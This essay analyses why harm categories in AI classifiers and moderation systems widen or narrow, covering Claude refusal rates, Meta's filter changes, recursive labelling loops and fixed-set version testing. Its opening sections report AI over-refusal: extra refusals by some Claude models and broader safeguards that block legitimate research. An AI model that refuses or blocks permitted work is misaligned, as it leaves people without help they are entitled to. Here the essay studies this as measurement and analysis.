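Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 5 fit the idea that greater caution makes a category wider. Opus 4.5's extra refusals were mainly in areas such as chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. The other models do not follow this trend: the difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was within the margin of error, and Haiku 5.5 improved on both kinds of request.

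The table mixes models of different sizes and different sets of requests, so it is not a proper time series. Even for Opus 4.1 alone, the reported refusal rate is 0.08 per cent in its own system card and 0.13 per cent in the later comparison. Anthropic also updated some of its test prompts between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

Anthropic sometimes changes the boundary deliberately. Its filters for Fable 5, a Claude model, had blocked searches for security flaws in source code, but it began to allow them with Opus 5, another Claude model. For Fable 5.1, which has stronger hacking abilities, it chose a "wider safety margin" and accepted that this would block some harmless work. Even so, the new filters produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. Opus 5.5 has broader biology safeguards than Haiku 5.5, and these also limit some legitimate research.

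These decisions make sense under the cost formula, because a miss does more harm when the model can help an attacker more. If a miss becomes 99 times as harmful as a false alarm instead of 9 times, the best threshold falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Categories could therefore widen with each more capable model even if no one reacted to reported misses. Rising stakes would cause this widening, which would look like a ratchet but could reverse if another safeguard reduced the harm from a miss.

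### Meta loosens its filters

In January 2025, Meta deliberately narrowed what its automatic filters would remove from Facebook and Instagram. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the filters would concentrate on illegal and severe violations, and that the company would usually wait for a user's report before acting on milder ones. Meta would also require much higher confidence before the filters removed anything. He called this a trade-off and said that Meta would catch "less bad stuff".

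According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. It then raised its thresholds, switched off some of its least accurate systems and added more checks. By the end of March, it reported half as many mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75 per cent.

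Over the first quarter, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.07–0.08 per cent, which Meta attributes to a burst of such posts in March. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose over the same period from 0.06–0.07 per cent to about 0.09 per cent, which Meta attributes partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes.

Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta did not explain how it calculated the fall in mistakes. The digital rights organisation SMEX argues that the prevalence figures probably understate milder violations, because looser filters detect fewer of them. This objection is weaker if Meta estimates prevalence from separate samples, as its later reports indicate, because a sample can include posts that no filter flagged. But the estimates would still depend on what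 reviewers count as a violation.

Those decisions alone can change the figures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) shows an increase in bullying and harassment on Facebook and attributes it largely to a change in reviewer training, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Either the measured category had widened or reviewers had begun to recognise violations they used to overlook. In both cases the labelling caused the increase, but a reader who saw only the headline figure would have thought that users were behaving worse.

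Meta has since published its precision, the share of removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025 it was more than 90 per cent on Facebook and 87 per cent on Instagram. By the middle of 2026 it was about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a software bug that briefly more than doubled the number of false alarms late in 2025.

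### Has anyone recorded a ratchet?

None of these records shows a true ratchet. To demonstrate one, a researcher would need to run the same borderline items through several successive versions of a system and find that each version flagged more of them. The researcher would also need to show that reports of misses prompted the changes and that complaints about false alarms failed to reverse them. The published figures mostly compare two versions at a time, on tests that change, and developers rarely explain why they moved a threshold.

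The absence of evidence is not strong reassurance, because companies choose which tests to report and publish averages over many topics. A category could keep widening in one small area without noticeably changing the average. However, the figures count against the idea that unequal penalties inevitably produce endless widening. Anthropic and Meta both had reasons to fear misses, yet each loosened some of its filters when false alarms became a problem.

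### Who fears being blamed?

People can widen a category without receiving any feedback, because they anticipate blame. A teacher who hears an ambiguous remark may report it as a threat because she imagines what parents would say if she ignored it and something happened. A single news story about another school may be enough to make her do this, even if she has never missed a threat herself.

A filter with fixed weights has no such foresight, and will treat the same message the same way the day after a scandal as it did before. A language model might become more cautious if its prompt mentioned the scandal, but it would more likely be imitating a human motive than fearing punishment.

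Blame still affects the people who build and run the filter, starting with those who choose the costs. If a miss does three times as much damage as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.25. But a manager who expects to be blamed nine times as severely for a miss has a personal reason to set it at 0.1. If the manager does so, the filter will also flag messages with a probability of harm between 0.1 and 0.25. This protects the manager, even though leaving those messages alone would be better for users.

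The same pressure can affect the data. After a scandal, a company may ask its staff to collect hundreds of examples like the message the filter missed, but no harmless messages that resemble it. Annotators may also protect themselves by marking doubtful messages as harmful if a supervisor checks only the messages they mark as harmless.

Unequal penalties could lead an organisation to ratchet its filter's threshold downwards, even if the filter itself has no such tendency. Lowering a threshold after a scandal looks responsible, whereas anyone who raises it later may be blamed for the next miss. Each manager may therefore leave the previous manager's threshold in place or lower it further.

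False alarms can attract blame too. Zuckerberg described mistaken removals as censorship, and once a company's critics see them that way, its managers have a reason to raise thresholds. The metrics a company publishes also affect which errors it is blamed for. If Meta reported only its precision, staff could improve the figure by leaving every doubtful post alone. Because it also reports prevalence, people can hold them responsible for the harmful posts that remain.

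## Does training on AI-generated labels make a category drift by itself?

Having people label messages is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have one model label them and train another on the results. A category could then change from one model to the next even if nobody has changed their mind about what counts as harmful, rewritten the policy or moved the threshold.

### The loop, step by step

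Recursive labelling works as follows:

1. People label a first batch of messages, and developers train a model on it.
2. The model labels a new batch.
3. Developers train a successor on the model's labels, sometimes mixed with new labels from people.
4. The successor labels the next batch, and so on.

A company can set up this loop without meaning to. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes photo software that suggests tags. Some users accept the tags and post their photos online, where the company later collects them to train the next version. If the first version tagged female doctors as nurses, the new training data includes that mistake.

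The training loss treats a label from a model like any other label. If each model perfectly reproduced the labels generated by its predecessor, the category would stay the same. Repeated training on AI-generated labels therefore moves a category only if errors enter the process, and where the category ends up depends on the size and direction of those errors.

### How human labels hold a category in place

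Suppose people would label 10 per cent of messages as harmful, and each new model flags a slightly larger share of messages than its training labels do. Call the extra share d. In every round, a share a of the training labels are anchor labels from people applying a fixed definition, and the previous model supplies the rest. Let x be the offset, or how far the share of harmful labels in the training data exceeds the people's 10 per cent. Then

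next x = (1 − a) × (x + d)

The model adds d to the offset in its training data, and the anchor labels, which have no offset, dilute the result. The offset stops changing when

x = d(1 − a) / a

If d is 0.02 and a is 0.1, the offset settles at 0.02 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 0.18. The training data then contain 28 per cent harmful labels, and the model trained on them flags 30 per cent of messages. About two thirds of this change happens in the first ten rounds. If a is 0, the offset grows by 0.02 every round until the filter flags everything.

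| Anchor labels in each round | Offset at which the labels settle | Share of messages the model finally flags |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 14% |
| 20% | 0.08 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.18 | 30% |
| 5% | 0.38 | 50% |
| 1% | 1.98 (more than is possible) | 100% |
| None | No limit | 100% |

A company that cut its share of anchor labels from 50 to 20 per cent might not notice much difference, but cutting it from 10 to 5 per cent would add 20 percentage points to the share of messages flagged. The same formula applies to a model that rates its own answers during training, where *a* is the share of ratings that come from outside.

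If d is negative, the category narrows in the same way.

### Random errors make a boundary wander

In the discussion so far, every model has made the same error. Errors that vary at random have a different effect, which *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) describes as a random walk. Each model starts from its predecessor's estimate and takes a step, which is smaller when there are more data. The steps go back and forth if the estimates are unbiased, but keep going the same way if they share a bias.

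Suppose the error in each round is typically 0.02 but equally likely to widen or narrow the category. Without anchor labels, the offset after 25 rounds is typically 0.02 × √25 = 0.10 in either direction, whereas a constant bias of 0.02 would produce an offset of 0.50. With 10 per cent anchor labels, the random offset typically stays around 0.04. A category therefore widens steadily only if the errors are consistently biased towards widening it.

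However, a company sees only one such walk, and a category that has widened 0.10 by chance looks much like one that has begun to widen steadily. To tell them apart, the company could repeat the whole loop several times from the same starting point with different random samples. Random errors would widen the category in some runs and narrow it in others, while a shared bias would tend to move it the same way in every run.

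Collecting more data helps less against bias than against random error. In Xu and colleagues' unbiased example, the walk stays near its starting point if the amount of data in round t grows slightly faster than t. In their biased example, the amount of data has to grow faster than t², even though the bias shrinks as data are added. No amount of data would remove a constant bias, such as a consistent misreading of one kind of message.

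Errors that seem random can also share a direction. *Break Step* (2026) reports that seven language models trained on their own text quickly lost variety when the software reused the same random draws in every generation. With new draws each time, all seven kept their variety, although three of the eight models in the study became incoherent anyway. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) isolates a single systematic error in image generators. Stopping the generation process slightly early leaves a little random noise in each image, which is enough by itself to make successive generations drift steadily away from the original images. Both studies concern generated text or images rather than labels, but they illustrate how a small repeated error accumulates.

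### What happened when models learned from model labels

The oldest evidence comes from pseudo-labelling, in which a network labels unlabelled examples and then trains on those labels. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues found in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) that the network fits its own mistakes and becomes more confident in them. They call this confirmation bias, a term borrowed from psychology.

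In one experiment, Arazo and colleagues trained a network to sort pictures into ten categories, with only 500 of the training pictures labelled by people. Each batch of 100 pictures contained about one human-labelled picture, and the network's error rate was 52 per cent. Putting at least 16 human-labelled pictures in each batch reduced the error rate to 35 per cent. The researchers also tried blending pairs of pictures and their labels, which makes a network less confident. Blending alone reduced the error rate to 32 per cent, and combining it with the 16-picture minimum reduced it to 14 per cent.

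These results fit the anchor-label model, in which raising the anchor share from 1 to 16 per cent reduces (1 − a) / a from 99 to about 5. But the extra human labels were repeats of the same 500. When Arazo and colleagues put 64 human labels in each batch, the error rate of the combined method rose again to 19 per cent, so a large share of anchor labels may not help much if most of them are repeats.

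Confirmation bias preserves a mistake but does not determine whether the mistake makes the category too broad or too narrow. If the first model wrongly labeled a certain kind of threat harmless, its successors would learn to do the same.

Taori and Hashimoto studied direction more closely. In their set-up, each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model to everything collected so far. They prove that if training never adds more than δ to the bias in the data, the model's total bias never exceeds

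δ × (m + k) / m

The share of anchor labels among the new examples is a = m / (m + k), so this limit equals d / a in the earlier notation. With d = 0.02 and a = 0.1, the limit is 0.20, the sum of the 0.18 in the training labels and the 0.02 the model adds.

They then ran the loop on three tasks.

| Task | Quantity tracked | New examples from the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures, half of them of dogs | Share labelled "dog" | 80% | Rose by 0.8 points in 90 rounds |
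| The same | The same | 50% | Rose by 0.3 points in 90 rounds |
| Describing photos of activities in which most people were women | Share labelled "female" | 80% | Rose from 90% to 97% in 16 rounds |
| The same | The same | 50% | Rose from 90% to 95% in 16 rounds |
| Completing sentences with a likely continuation | Share of toxic completions | 80% | Fell from 14.5% to 11.5% in 13 rounds |
| Completing sentences with some randomness | The same | 80% | Stayed at 14.5% |

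People had labelled about 70 per cent of the subjects in the activity photos female, so most of the exaggeration was already in the first model. For activities in which most people were men, the share labelled "male" rose instead. Toxicity fell because the first model was already less toxic than its training sentences, 23 per cent of which were toxic. In these experiments, the loop exaggerated whatever tendency the first model had.

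Taori and Hashimoto explain this with pictures of health workers that don't reveal each person's job. If two thirds are nurses, a model that always gives the most likely answer will label all of them nurses. A model that answers "nurse" two thirds of the time mislabels more pictures but preserves the proportions in the labels used to train the next model.

The same thing could happen to disputed cases of bullying. If 60 per cent of annotators call one kind of message bullying, a model that gives only yes-or-no verdicts may label all such messages bullying. If 40 per cent say the same of another kind, the model may label none of those messages bullying. The next model is then trained on labels that show no disagreement. The category has widened for the first kind of message and narrowed for the second, so it could grow or shrink overall.

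Yes-or-no verdicts can also make anchor labels useless. Suppose the previous model called every message of a certain kind harmful, and people who all call such messages harmless supply 10 per cent of the new labels. The successor will score these messages at about 0.9, so with a threshold of 0.5 it will flag all of them, as its predecessor did. The anchor-label formula assumes that the labels a model produces have the same mix as the labels it learned from. Developers can come closer to meeting that assumption by training the successor on scores instead of verdicts, or by giving anchor labels much more weight.

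*Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) describes a longer loop with 25 generations of image classifiers. From the third model onwards, all labels come from the previous model, after a step that makes them more confident. If the previous model gives two categories probabilities of 60% and 40%, this step changes them to about 98% and 2%. The study measures how certain the models are, how far their internal signals move and how well they cover rare categories. A test of concept creep would also have to track whether one category takes in more of a fixed set of borderline images.

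### Model collapse is a different problem

Public discussion of models that learn from other models has mostly been about model collapse, in which models trained on text or images generated by earlier models gradually get worse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output varies little and bears little resemblance to the original data.

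In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Performance worsened over the generations when the training data included none of the original data, but only slightly when it included a random 10 per cent.

The main cause of drift is that samples are finite. If one sentence in a million describes a rare form of abuse, a generated sample of 100,000 sentences will probably contain no example of it. The next model then has no examples to learn from, and the loss is permanent unless someone adds outside data.

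In recursive labelling, by contrast, real users still write the messages, so rare kinds of abuse continue to arrive and only the labels may be wrong. Category drift is a change in how a model classifies those messages, whereas collapse is a change in what a model generates. Collapse can lead to drift if developers use a model to write training examples for a filter. If rare forms of abuse disappeared from the examples, the filter might stop recognising them, which would narrow the category.

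The best-known reply to the research on collapse is that developers do not usually throw old data away. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models on children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the models got steadily worse at predicting the original kind of text. When the researchers instead added the new stories to all the old ones, later models did as well as the first or better. More data alone was not enough, because the models also deteriorated when each generation got a larger but entirely generated dataset.

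Dohmatob and colleagues showed that a simple linear model's error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replace the previous generation's. Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended that argument to prove that the error stays below a fixed limit if the data accumulate. Generation i then adds an error proportional to 1/i², and the sum of 1/i² over all generations never exceeds about 1.64.

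Later work qualifies this result without overturning it. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), accumulating a large amount of generated data can still leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) cites a finding that performance declines slowly if each generation trains on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data. It also notes that researchers use "model collapse" to mean several things, which partly explains why they disagree about whether it is avoidable.

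Keeping the original data helps less against a constant bias in labels. Suppose developers keep the original human labels and all later ones, and each round adds an equally large batch labelled by the latest model. If each model again adds 0.02, the offset rises by 0.02/2 in the first round, 0.02/3 in the second, 0.02/4 in the third, and so on. The total has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly. It is about 0.04 after 10 rounds and 0.08 after 100, compared with 0.20 after 10 rounds if each new batch replaces the old data. A steady supply of new human labels can stop this widening, which the old labels only slow.

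### An error that seven language models share

Language models already label large amounts of text, and *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, October 2026) found that they make a consistent error when labelling toxicity. The study compared models' labels with those of crowd workers on 1.25 million comments from news sites. The workers called 7.6 per cent of the comments toxic, while Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, flagged 22 per cent.

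Much of the difference came from comments that address someone directly. Haiku flagged 12 per cent of the non-toxic comments without "you" or a related word, and 51 per cent of those with at least four such words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6 and 10 per cent. For example, Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you".

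The crowd raters probably hadn't missed subtle rudeness. Even among comments that no rater found toxic, Haiku's false alarm rate rose from 8 per cent for comments without words such as "you" to 43 per cent for those with four or more. When Yue and Vance replaced "you" with third-person words in clearly non-toxic replies deep in a discussion, the share that Haiku flagged fell from 28 to 20 per cent.

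The seven language models tested included open models from several developers. Even when each model flagged only as many comments as the crowd did, its false-alarm rate was 3.3 to 5.1 times as high for comments with at least four second-person words as for comments with none. Switching to another developer's model would therefore not reliably remove the error.

The error can create false trends. Replies deeper in a discussion address other people more often, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the crowd's labels showed it falling by 0.12 points. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself made this distortion larger. The prompt whose labels best matched human labels also made it larger, so a company could choose its prompt carefully and still make the problem worse.

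The study provides good evidence of a consistent bias in one direction, but it measures only one round of labelling. If a company used Haiku for 90 per cent of its labels and people for the rest, the share of harmful labels would be about 13 percentage points too high from the first round and would stay there, because Haiku's weights are fixed. For the category to keep widening, each successor model would have to add new errors to those it learned from its training labels. This might happen if developers built every successor from a language model that already over-flags "you", but a successor might also just copy the labels.

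The extra cases also do not resemble concept creep, because a friendly reading recommendation is neither a milder harm nor a new kind of harm. The models seem to associate a feature of many insults with toxicity, so they classify comments as toxic that no rater considered harmful.

### How a cautious threshold could widen a category repeatedly

Unequal penalties could bias every round of training. In the earlier example with two bell curves, a ninefold penalty for misses lowered the threshold to 0.1 and moved the boundary once, to a severity of −0.10. But the boundary may move again if the filter's verdicts are used as labels to train its successor.

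The successor learns that messages above −0.10 are harmful and those below are harmless. Few models learn such a sharp edge perfectly, so the successor's score will probably rise gradually around that point. Suppose the score is 0.5 at a severity of −0.10 and 0.1 at −0.20. If the company again uses a threshold of 0.1, the boundary moves to −0.20. The next successor learns from these labels and moves the boundary to −0.30. After nine rounds the boundary is at −1, and the filter flags most harmless messages.

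The company has used the same cautious threshold throughout, but it has applied it to labels that the threshold had already shifted. With a threshold of 0.5, the boundary in this example would never move, so the company could use 0.5 to produce labels and 0.1 only to decide what to remove. One-sided error reports could create a similar repeated bias if each round of corrections went into the next model's labels.

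This calculation is for a hypothetical filter, and the size of each step depends on how gradually the score rises. Still, this mechanism is the most direct way recursive labelling could turn a reasonable preference for caution into a steady widening of the category.

### When people learn from the model

Anchor labels keep a category from drifting only if the people who supply them don't change their judgement to match the model's. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants. Models amplified a bias in human judgements, and people who interacted with the models then became more biased. Participants were often unaware of the models' influence.

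The bias grew significantly more than it did when people interacted with other people. Glickman and Sharot attribute this both to the models' tendency to amplify biases and to the way people perceive AI systems. The models may amplify bias much as in Taori and Hashimoto's example of nurses and doctors, where a slight majority in the data becomes a unanimous answer. A person who sees only the model's answers couldn't tell that the original judgements were almost evenly divided.

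A much smaller study looked at annotators directly. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to assign topics to paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview without help and another with GPT-4's suggestions, which they could correct.

Experts who worked alone chose 44 per cent of the topics that GPT-4 assigned, while those who saw its suggestions chose 71 per cent and worked more than twice as fast. Part of the increase in agreement may be legitimate, since a suggestion can draw attention to a topic that an expert would have missed. The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were only four experts and four interviews.

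Suggestions also affected which topics the experts thought of. In an earlier stage, two experts who worked without suggestions agreed on 27 topics, while two who saw GPT-4's list ended up with 12. Five topics on the final list, including civil society advocacy and policing, had no counterpart in GPT-4's list. Annotators who start from a model's suggestions might therefore overlook a new kind of abuse that the model doesn't recognise, which would keep the category too narrow.

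In the anchor-label model, such influence reduces the effective share of anchor labels. Suppose annotators who see the model's verdicts move halfway from their own judgement to the model's, roughly the share of the gap that closed in Choi and colleagues' study. Then 10 per cent anchor labels have only the effect of 5 per cent independent ones, and the offset in the earlier example rises from 0.18 to 0.38. If annotators accepted every suggestion, their labels would no longer act as anchors, even though they came from people. A company can avoid this by having some annotators label messages before they see any verdict.

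### How closely does the loop resemble cultural transmission?

Recursive labelling resembles a chain of teachers and pupils. Each pupil learns a category from examples the previous one classified, and may have no contact with the people who first defined it. Psychologists and linguists study such chains as iterated learning, for example by having each participant learn an artificial language from the previous participant's answers.

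Transmission of this kind can stabilize instead of ending in collapse or endless drift. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* uses simple neural networks as the learners and predicts that successive generations can settle on a stable, structured dataset. The paper contrasts this with model collapse, but cautions that the theory would have to cover more realistic networks and data. The category in a chain of filters might likewise stop changing once each successor could learn it without error.

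The labelling loop lacks several parts of human transmission. A pupil who hears someone call a forgotten lunch invitation bullying can ask why, compare it with what other people say, or object. A successor model receives the label without the reasons and has no way to dispute it. Influence runs only from the older model to the newer one, whereas models that interact in a group can settle on a convention by responding to one another. A successor also lacks the motives that people may have for passing on a wider concept.

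The loops in which people learn from models are closer to cultural change. Someone who starts to classify abuse as a chatbot does can use the word that way at work, teach that use to others and later apply it as an annotator. Other people can object, and the person can give reasons that did not come from the model. Glickman and Sharot's experiments show that a model can change people's judgements, but they did not follow a harm concept through a community. A study that did so would need to compare how groups that use the same model and groups that use none judge the same borderline cases over several years.

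## When is a wider category a mistake, and can it be reversed?

A category can widen for a good reason, so evidence that it has widened is not enough to show that something has gone wrong. Levari and colleagues illustrate this by contrasting "ripe" with "assault".

### Relative and fixed concepts

"Ripe" is a relative concept that shoppers use to pick the best of the fruit on sale, so its boundary should depend on what is available. The boundary of "assault" should not depend on how common assaults are, because the word helps to determine whether the police may arrest someone, and a punch does the same damage in a peaceful town as in a violent one. Levari and colleagues put felonies, field goals and tumours in the same group as assault.

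A concept that is fixed in this sense can still change. A legislature can redefine assault, and a sport can change its rules on field goals. But it would be a mistake to let the boundary move merely because cases had become rare.

Some jobs need both concepts that depend on the other cases at hand and concepts that stay fixed. Emergency department staff judge whose case is most urgent by comparing the patients who are waiting, but whether someone's arm is broken doesn't depend on the other patients. Likewise, a police force that sees little violent crime may spend more time on jaywalking without recording it as assault.

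### Reasons for widening a concept

People can often defend a wider concept by pointing to harm that they used to overlook. Haslam and colleagues give the example of counting negligent parenting as abuse even when it involves no violence. A neglected child can starve or suffer serious injury without anyone hitting them, and this would be just as good a reason for the wider concept if violence against children were common. Michele Cascardi and Cathy Brown call a thoughtful change of this kind "meaningful expansion". By contrast, a participant in the dot experiments who began to call purple dots blue could not have named any feature of the dots that they had previously missed.

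Philosophers call assessing and improving concepts conceptual engineering. In *Conceptual Engineering and the Dynamics of Linguistic Intervention*, Gibbons says that someone might expand "violence" to stress how serious certain non-physical acts are, or "harm" to make it easier to regulate behaviour that they think the law should regulate. Both reasons appeal to the effects of the change, but a useful effect is not enough to justify a change, since a government could find it useful to count peaceful protest as terrorism. Marques (2020), in *Amelioration v. perversion*, therefore asks how to judge whether revising a concept is morally and politically legitimate.

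Changes in concepts can also be part of moral progress. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams describes progress in moral belief as a deeper understanding of existing concepts such as justice, including what they apply to. Other philosophers add that people sometimes need a new concept. In the American women's movement of the late 1960s and 1970s, women met to compare experiences that many had thought were private misfortunes, and the movement gave these experiences names such as "sexual harassment".

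People can also recognise more cases without changing the concept. When the #MeToo hashtag spread in 2017, many reports described conduct that already counted as harassment but that the public had not known about. A researcher who only counted accusations might mistake the rise for concept creep. The concept changes if people change their minds about what belongs in it, for example by coming to believe that men can be victims of sexual violence.

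However, the reasons a person gives for widening a concept may not be what changed their mind. Someone whose standard loosened as serious cases became rare can still find a plausible argument for the wider concept afterwards. That argument may be sound even though it did not cause the change.

### Do wider concepts trivialise serious harm?

Critics often argue that widening a concept weakens the words people need for the worst cases. Quillette's *the boy who inflated the concept of wolf* (2019) compares this to printing too much money. Speakers who apply an emotive word to new things draw on its force, and the word loses some of that force each time.

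Gibbons describes how a wider concept can harm the people who use it. If someone calls a controversial campus lecture traumatic, listeners with a narrower concept of trauma may think the person is exaggerating. They may then doubt the person's other claims, including those that fit the narrower concept.

*On Public Reason & Inflated Concepts* discusses a different worry, raised by the legal philosopher John Tasioulas. In what he calls "conceptual overreach", a concept absorbs demands that do not belong to it. "Human rights", for instance, may come to stand for a complete political programme instead of one consideration among several. People then lose a useful distinction, even if the phrase keeps all its force.

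Liao and Hansen write in *Conceptual Inflation* that theorists have raised such worries for more than three decades without always being clear about what inflation is or why it is bad. It helps to separate two changes, a word coming to cover more cases and a word coming to express weaker condemnation. The comparison with monetary inflation assumes that the first causes the second.

*Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious* (Dakin, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption in five studies with 1,819 Americans. Participants learned about severe, marginal or mixed examples of workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment. All five studies supported the prediction that people who saw marginal examples would regard the harm associated with the concept as less serious than people who saw severe ones.

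They also made a stronger prediction, that adding marginal examples to severe ones would lower perceived seriousness by more than averaging would. For example, if people rate the harm at 8 out of 10 after severe examples and 4 after marginal ones, averaging would give 6 after an even mixture, whereas a disproportionate effect might give 5. Dakin and colleagues report that the studies did not consistently support this prediction.

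The results are good evidence that a broader concept sounds less serious, but that impression may be partly accurate. If "bullying" now includes a forgotten lunch invitation, the typical case of bullying is milder. Broadening a concept trivialises harm only if people take the severe cases less seriously, and a lower rating for the concept as a whole does not establish that. Range-frequency theory predicts that people will judge a severe case as more serious when they see it alongside mild ones, because it ranks higher among them.

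The loss is more likely to matter when people have only the word to go on. A manager who reads that an employee "experienced bullying" has to guess what happened and may guess something mild. Describing the acts would prevent this misunderstanding without narrowing the concept.

Some evidence also links broad concepts to taking victims more seriously. Haslam and colleagues cite research in which people with broader concepts of sexism and sexual harassment were more likely to think that a woman who faced sexism at work deserved compensation. This correlation doesn't show that the broader concepts caused that view.

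### What could justify a change in a classifier?

A trained classifier gives a score without a reason. Suppose that a new version of a bullying filter flags messages about shunning that the old version allowed. Whether this is a mistake depends on the definition that the filter is supposed to apply:

- If the definition already covered shunning, the old version was missing cases and the new one applies the same concept better, much as the public did after #MeToo.
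- If the company has added shunning to its definition, the change is as good as the company's reasons for adding it.
- If the definition excludes shunning, the change is an error, even if some people would welcome it.

In all three cases, the justification comes from the people who set the definition, because the filter cannot provide one.

This standard is harder to apply when an organisation has more than one definition. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective API, publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that Jigsaw's instructions let annotators call a comment toxic if it met either condition. A rude joke that is unlikely to make anyone leave is therefore toxic under the instructions but not under the public definition.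 If a new version stopped flagging such jokes, it would move closer to the public definition and further from the instructions.

Some moderation models, such as Llama Guard, work from a definition in the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues note that whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition. That person's reasons therefore have to justify the category.

### Could a model find a gap in its definition?

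A language model can produce arguments as well as verdicts, so it might sometimes supply the justification for a change to a category. Suppose a school counts aggression as bullying only if it is repeated, and a pupil posts one humiliating video that classmates forward for weeks. A model applying the school's definition might produce the argument that the pupil acted only once but the victim is suffering repeatedly, that the school probably required repetition because repeated attacks do more lasting damage, and that the video does the same damage.

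A teacher who had never thought of this argument could check it for herself. If it is sound, its source doesn't matter, and the model has found a real gap in the definition, as a new member of staff might have. On this view, a reason can justify changing a definition even if the people who set it haven't thought of it, so the reason for including the video was good before anyone at the school had heard it.

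The model's argument may have nothing to do with why it flagged the video. It might have flagged the video because of the insulting words in the description, and generate a plausible justification only when someone asks. People do this too, but a model is easier to test. Researchers could change the description so that the pupil deletes the video before anyone forwards it, leave the insults in, and see whether the verdict changes. They could also ask the model for its best argument for a narrower definition. If the arguments for both definitions are equally good, they may be useful to the school, but the model's preference for one of them carries little weight.

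Finding a gap in a definition does not give a model the authority to close it. A police officer may be right that the law on assault overlooks some serious harm, but cannot arrest people for what the law ought to forbid. Pupils who followed a school's published rule would likewise have grounds for complaint if a model began to enforce a better one without notice. The model should therefore report the gap and keep applying the old definition until the school changes it.

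### Testing versions on the same items

It is much easier to find out whether a model's category has changed than whether a society's has. Researchers can study old books and questionnaires, but they cannot show a new case to the public of 1980. Old diagnostic manuals survive, but only today's clinicians can apply them to today's patients. If a developer keeps an old model, anyone with access can give it and the new one the same messages and compare their responses.

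A basic test has four steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of messages, including many borderline ones, and keep them out of the training data.
2. Record the old version's verdicts, along with its threshold, its prompt and the date.
3. Run the new version on exactly the same messages.
4. Count the messages that entered the category (a) and those that left it (b).

The net change is a − b. If each changed message were equally likely to have entered or left, then

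z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

would usually lie between −2 and 2. Suppose that 60 messages enter a harm category and 20 leave it. Then z is 40 / √80, or about 4.5, so the category has almost certainly widened for messages of this kind. If 40 enter and 40 leave, z is 0 and the category is no larger, but 80 verdicts have still changed. A company that tracked only the share of flagged messages would not notice.

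The test shows that the category has changed, but not whether the change is an improvement. To judge that, people have to label the messages whose classification changed, using a fixed definition. If the system's answers vary at random, the tester should also run each version several times to avoid mistaking this variation for drift. A fixed set of test messages gradually becomes outdated because it lacks the slang and kinds of abuse that appear later. Developers can add a new set each year, as long as they keep the old ones unchanged.

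### How Perspective API changed without notice

Perspective API shows what can happen when users do not run such tests. Researchers have used its toxicity scores since 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time and announced some updates in an online group, but said it could not announce all of them. Users could not keep an earlier version.

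In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts by sending its texts to Perspective again in February 2023. The dataset contains about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt and a continuation so that researchers could test whether language models complete the prompts with toxic text.

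| | Published scores (before September 2020) | New scores (February 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a toxicity score above 0.5 | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average toxicity score of the prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |
| Full sentences scoring below 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |

Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49 per cent fall in toxic prompts, though their counts give 46 per cent. Only 232 prompts entered the toxic category while about 10,000 left it, so the category narrowed, which is the opposite of concept creep.

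Some of the change looks like a correction. The score for the prompt "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and the score for one about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The largest increases were mostly for prompts with crude insults that the old model had missed. But these are the most extreme examples, and Jigsaw published no record of changes that would explain the rest.

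The figures probably also overstate how much the category narrowed for ordinary text. The dataset's creators used Perspective's scores to pick equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of the scale. Highly toxic sentences are rare on the web, so the top quarter probably contained many harmless ones that the old model had scored too high. Almost any later model with different faults would have scored those sentences lower.

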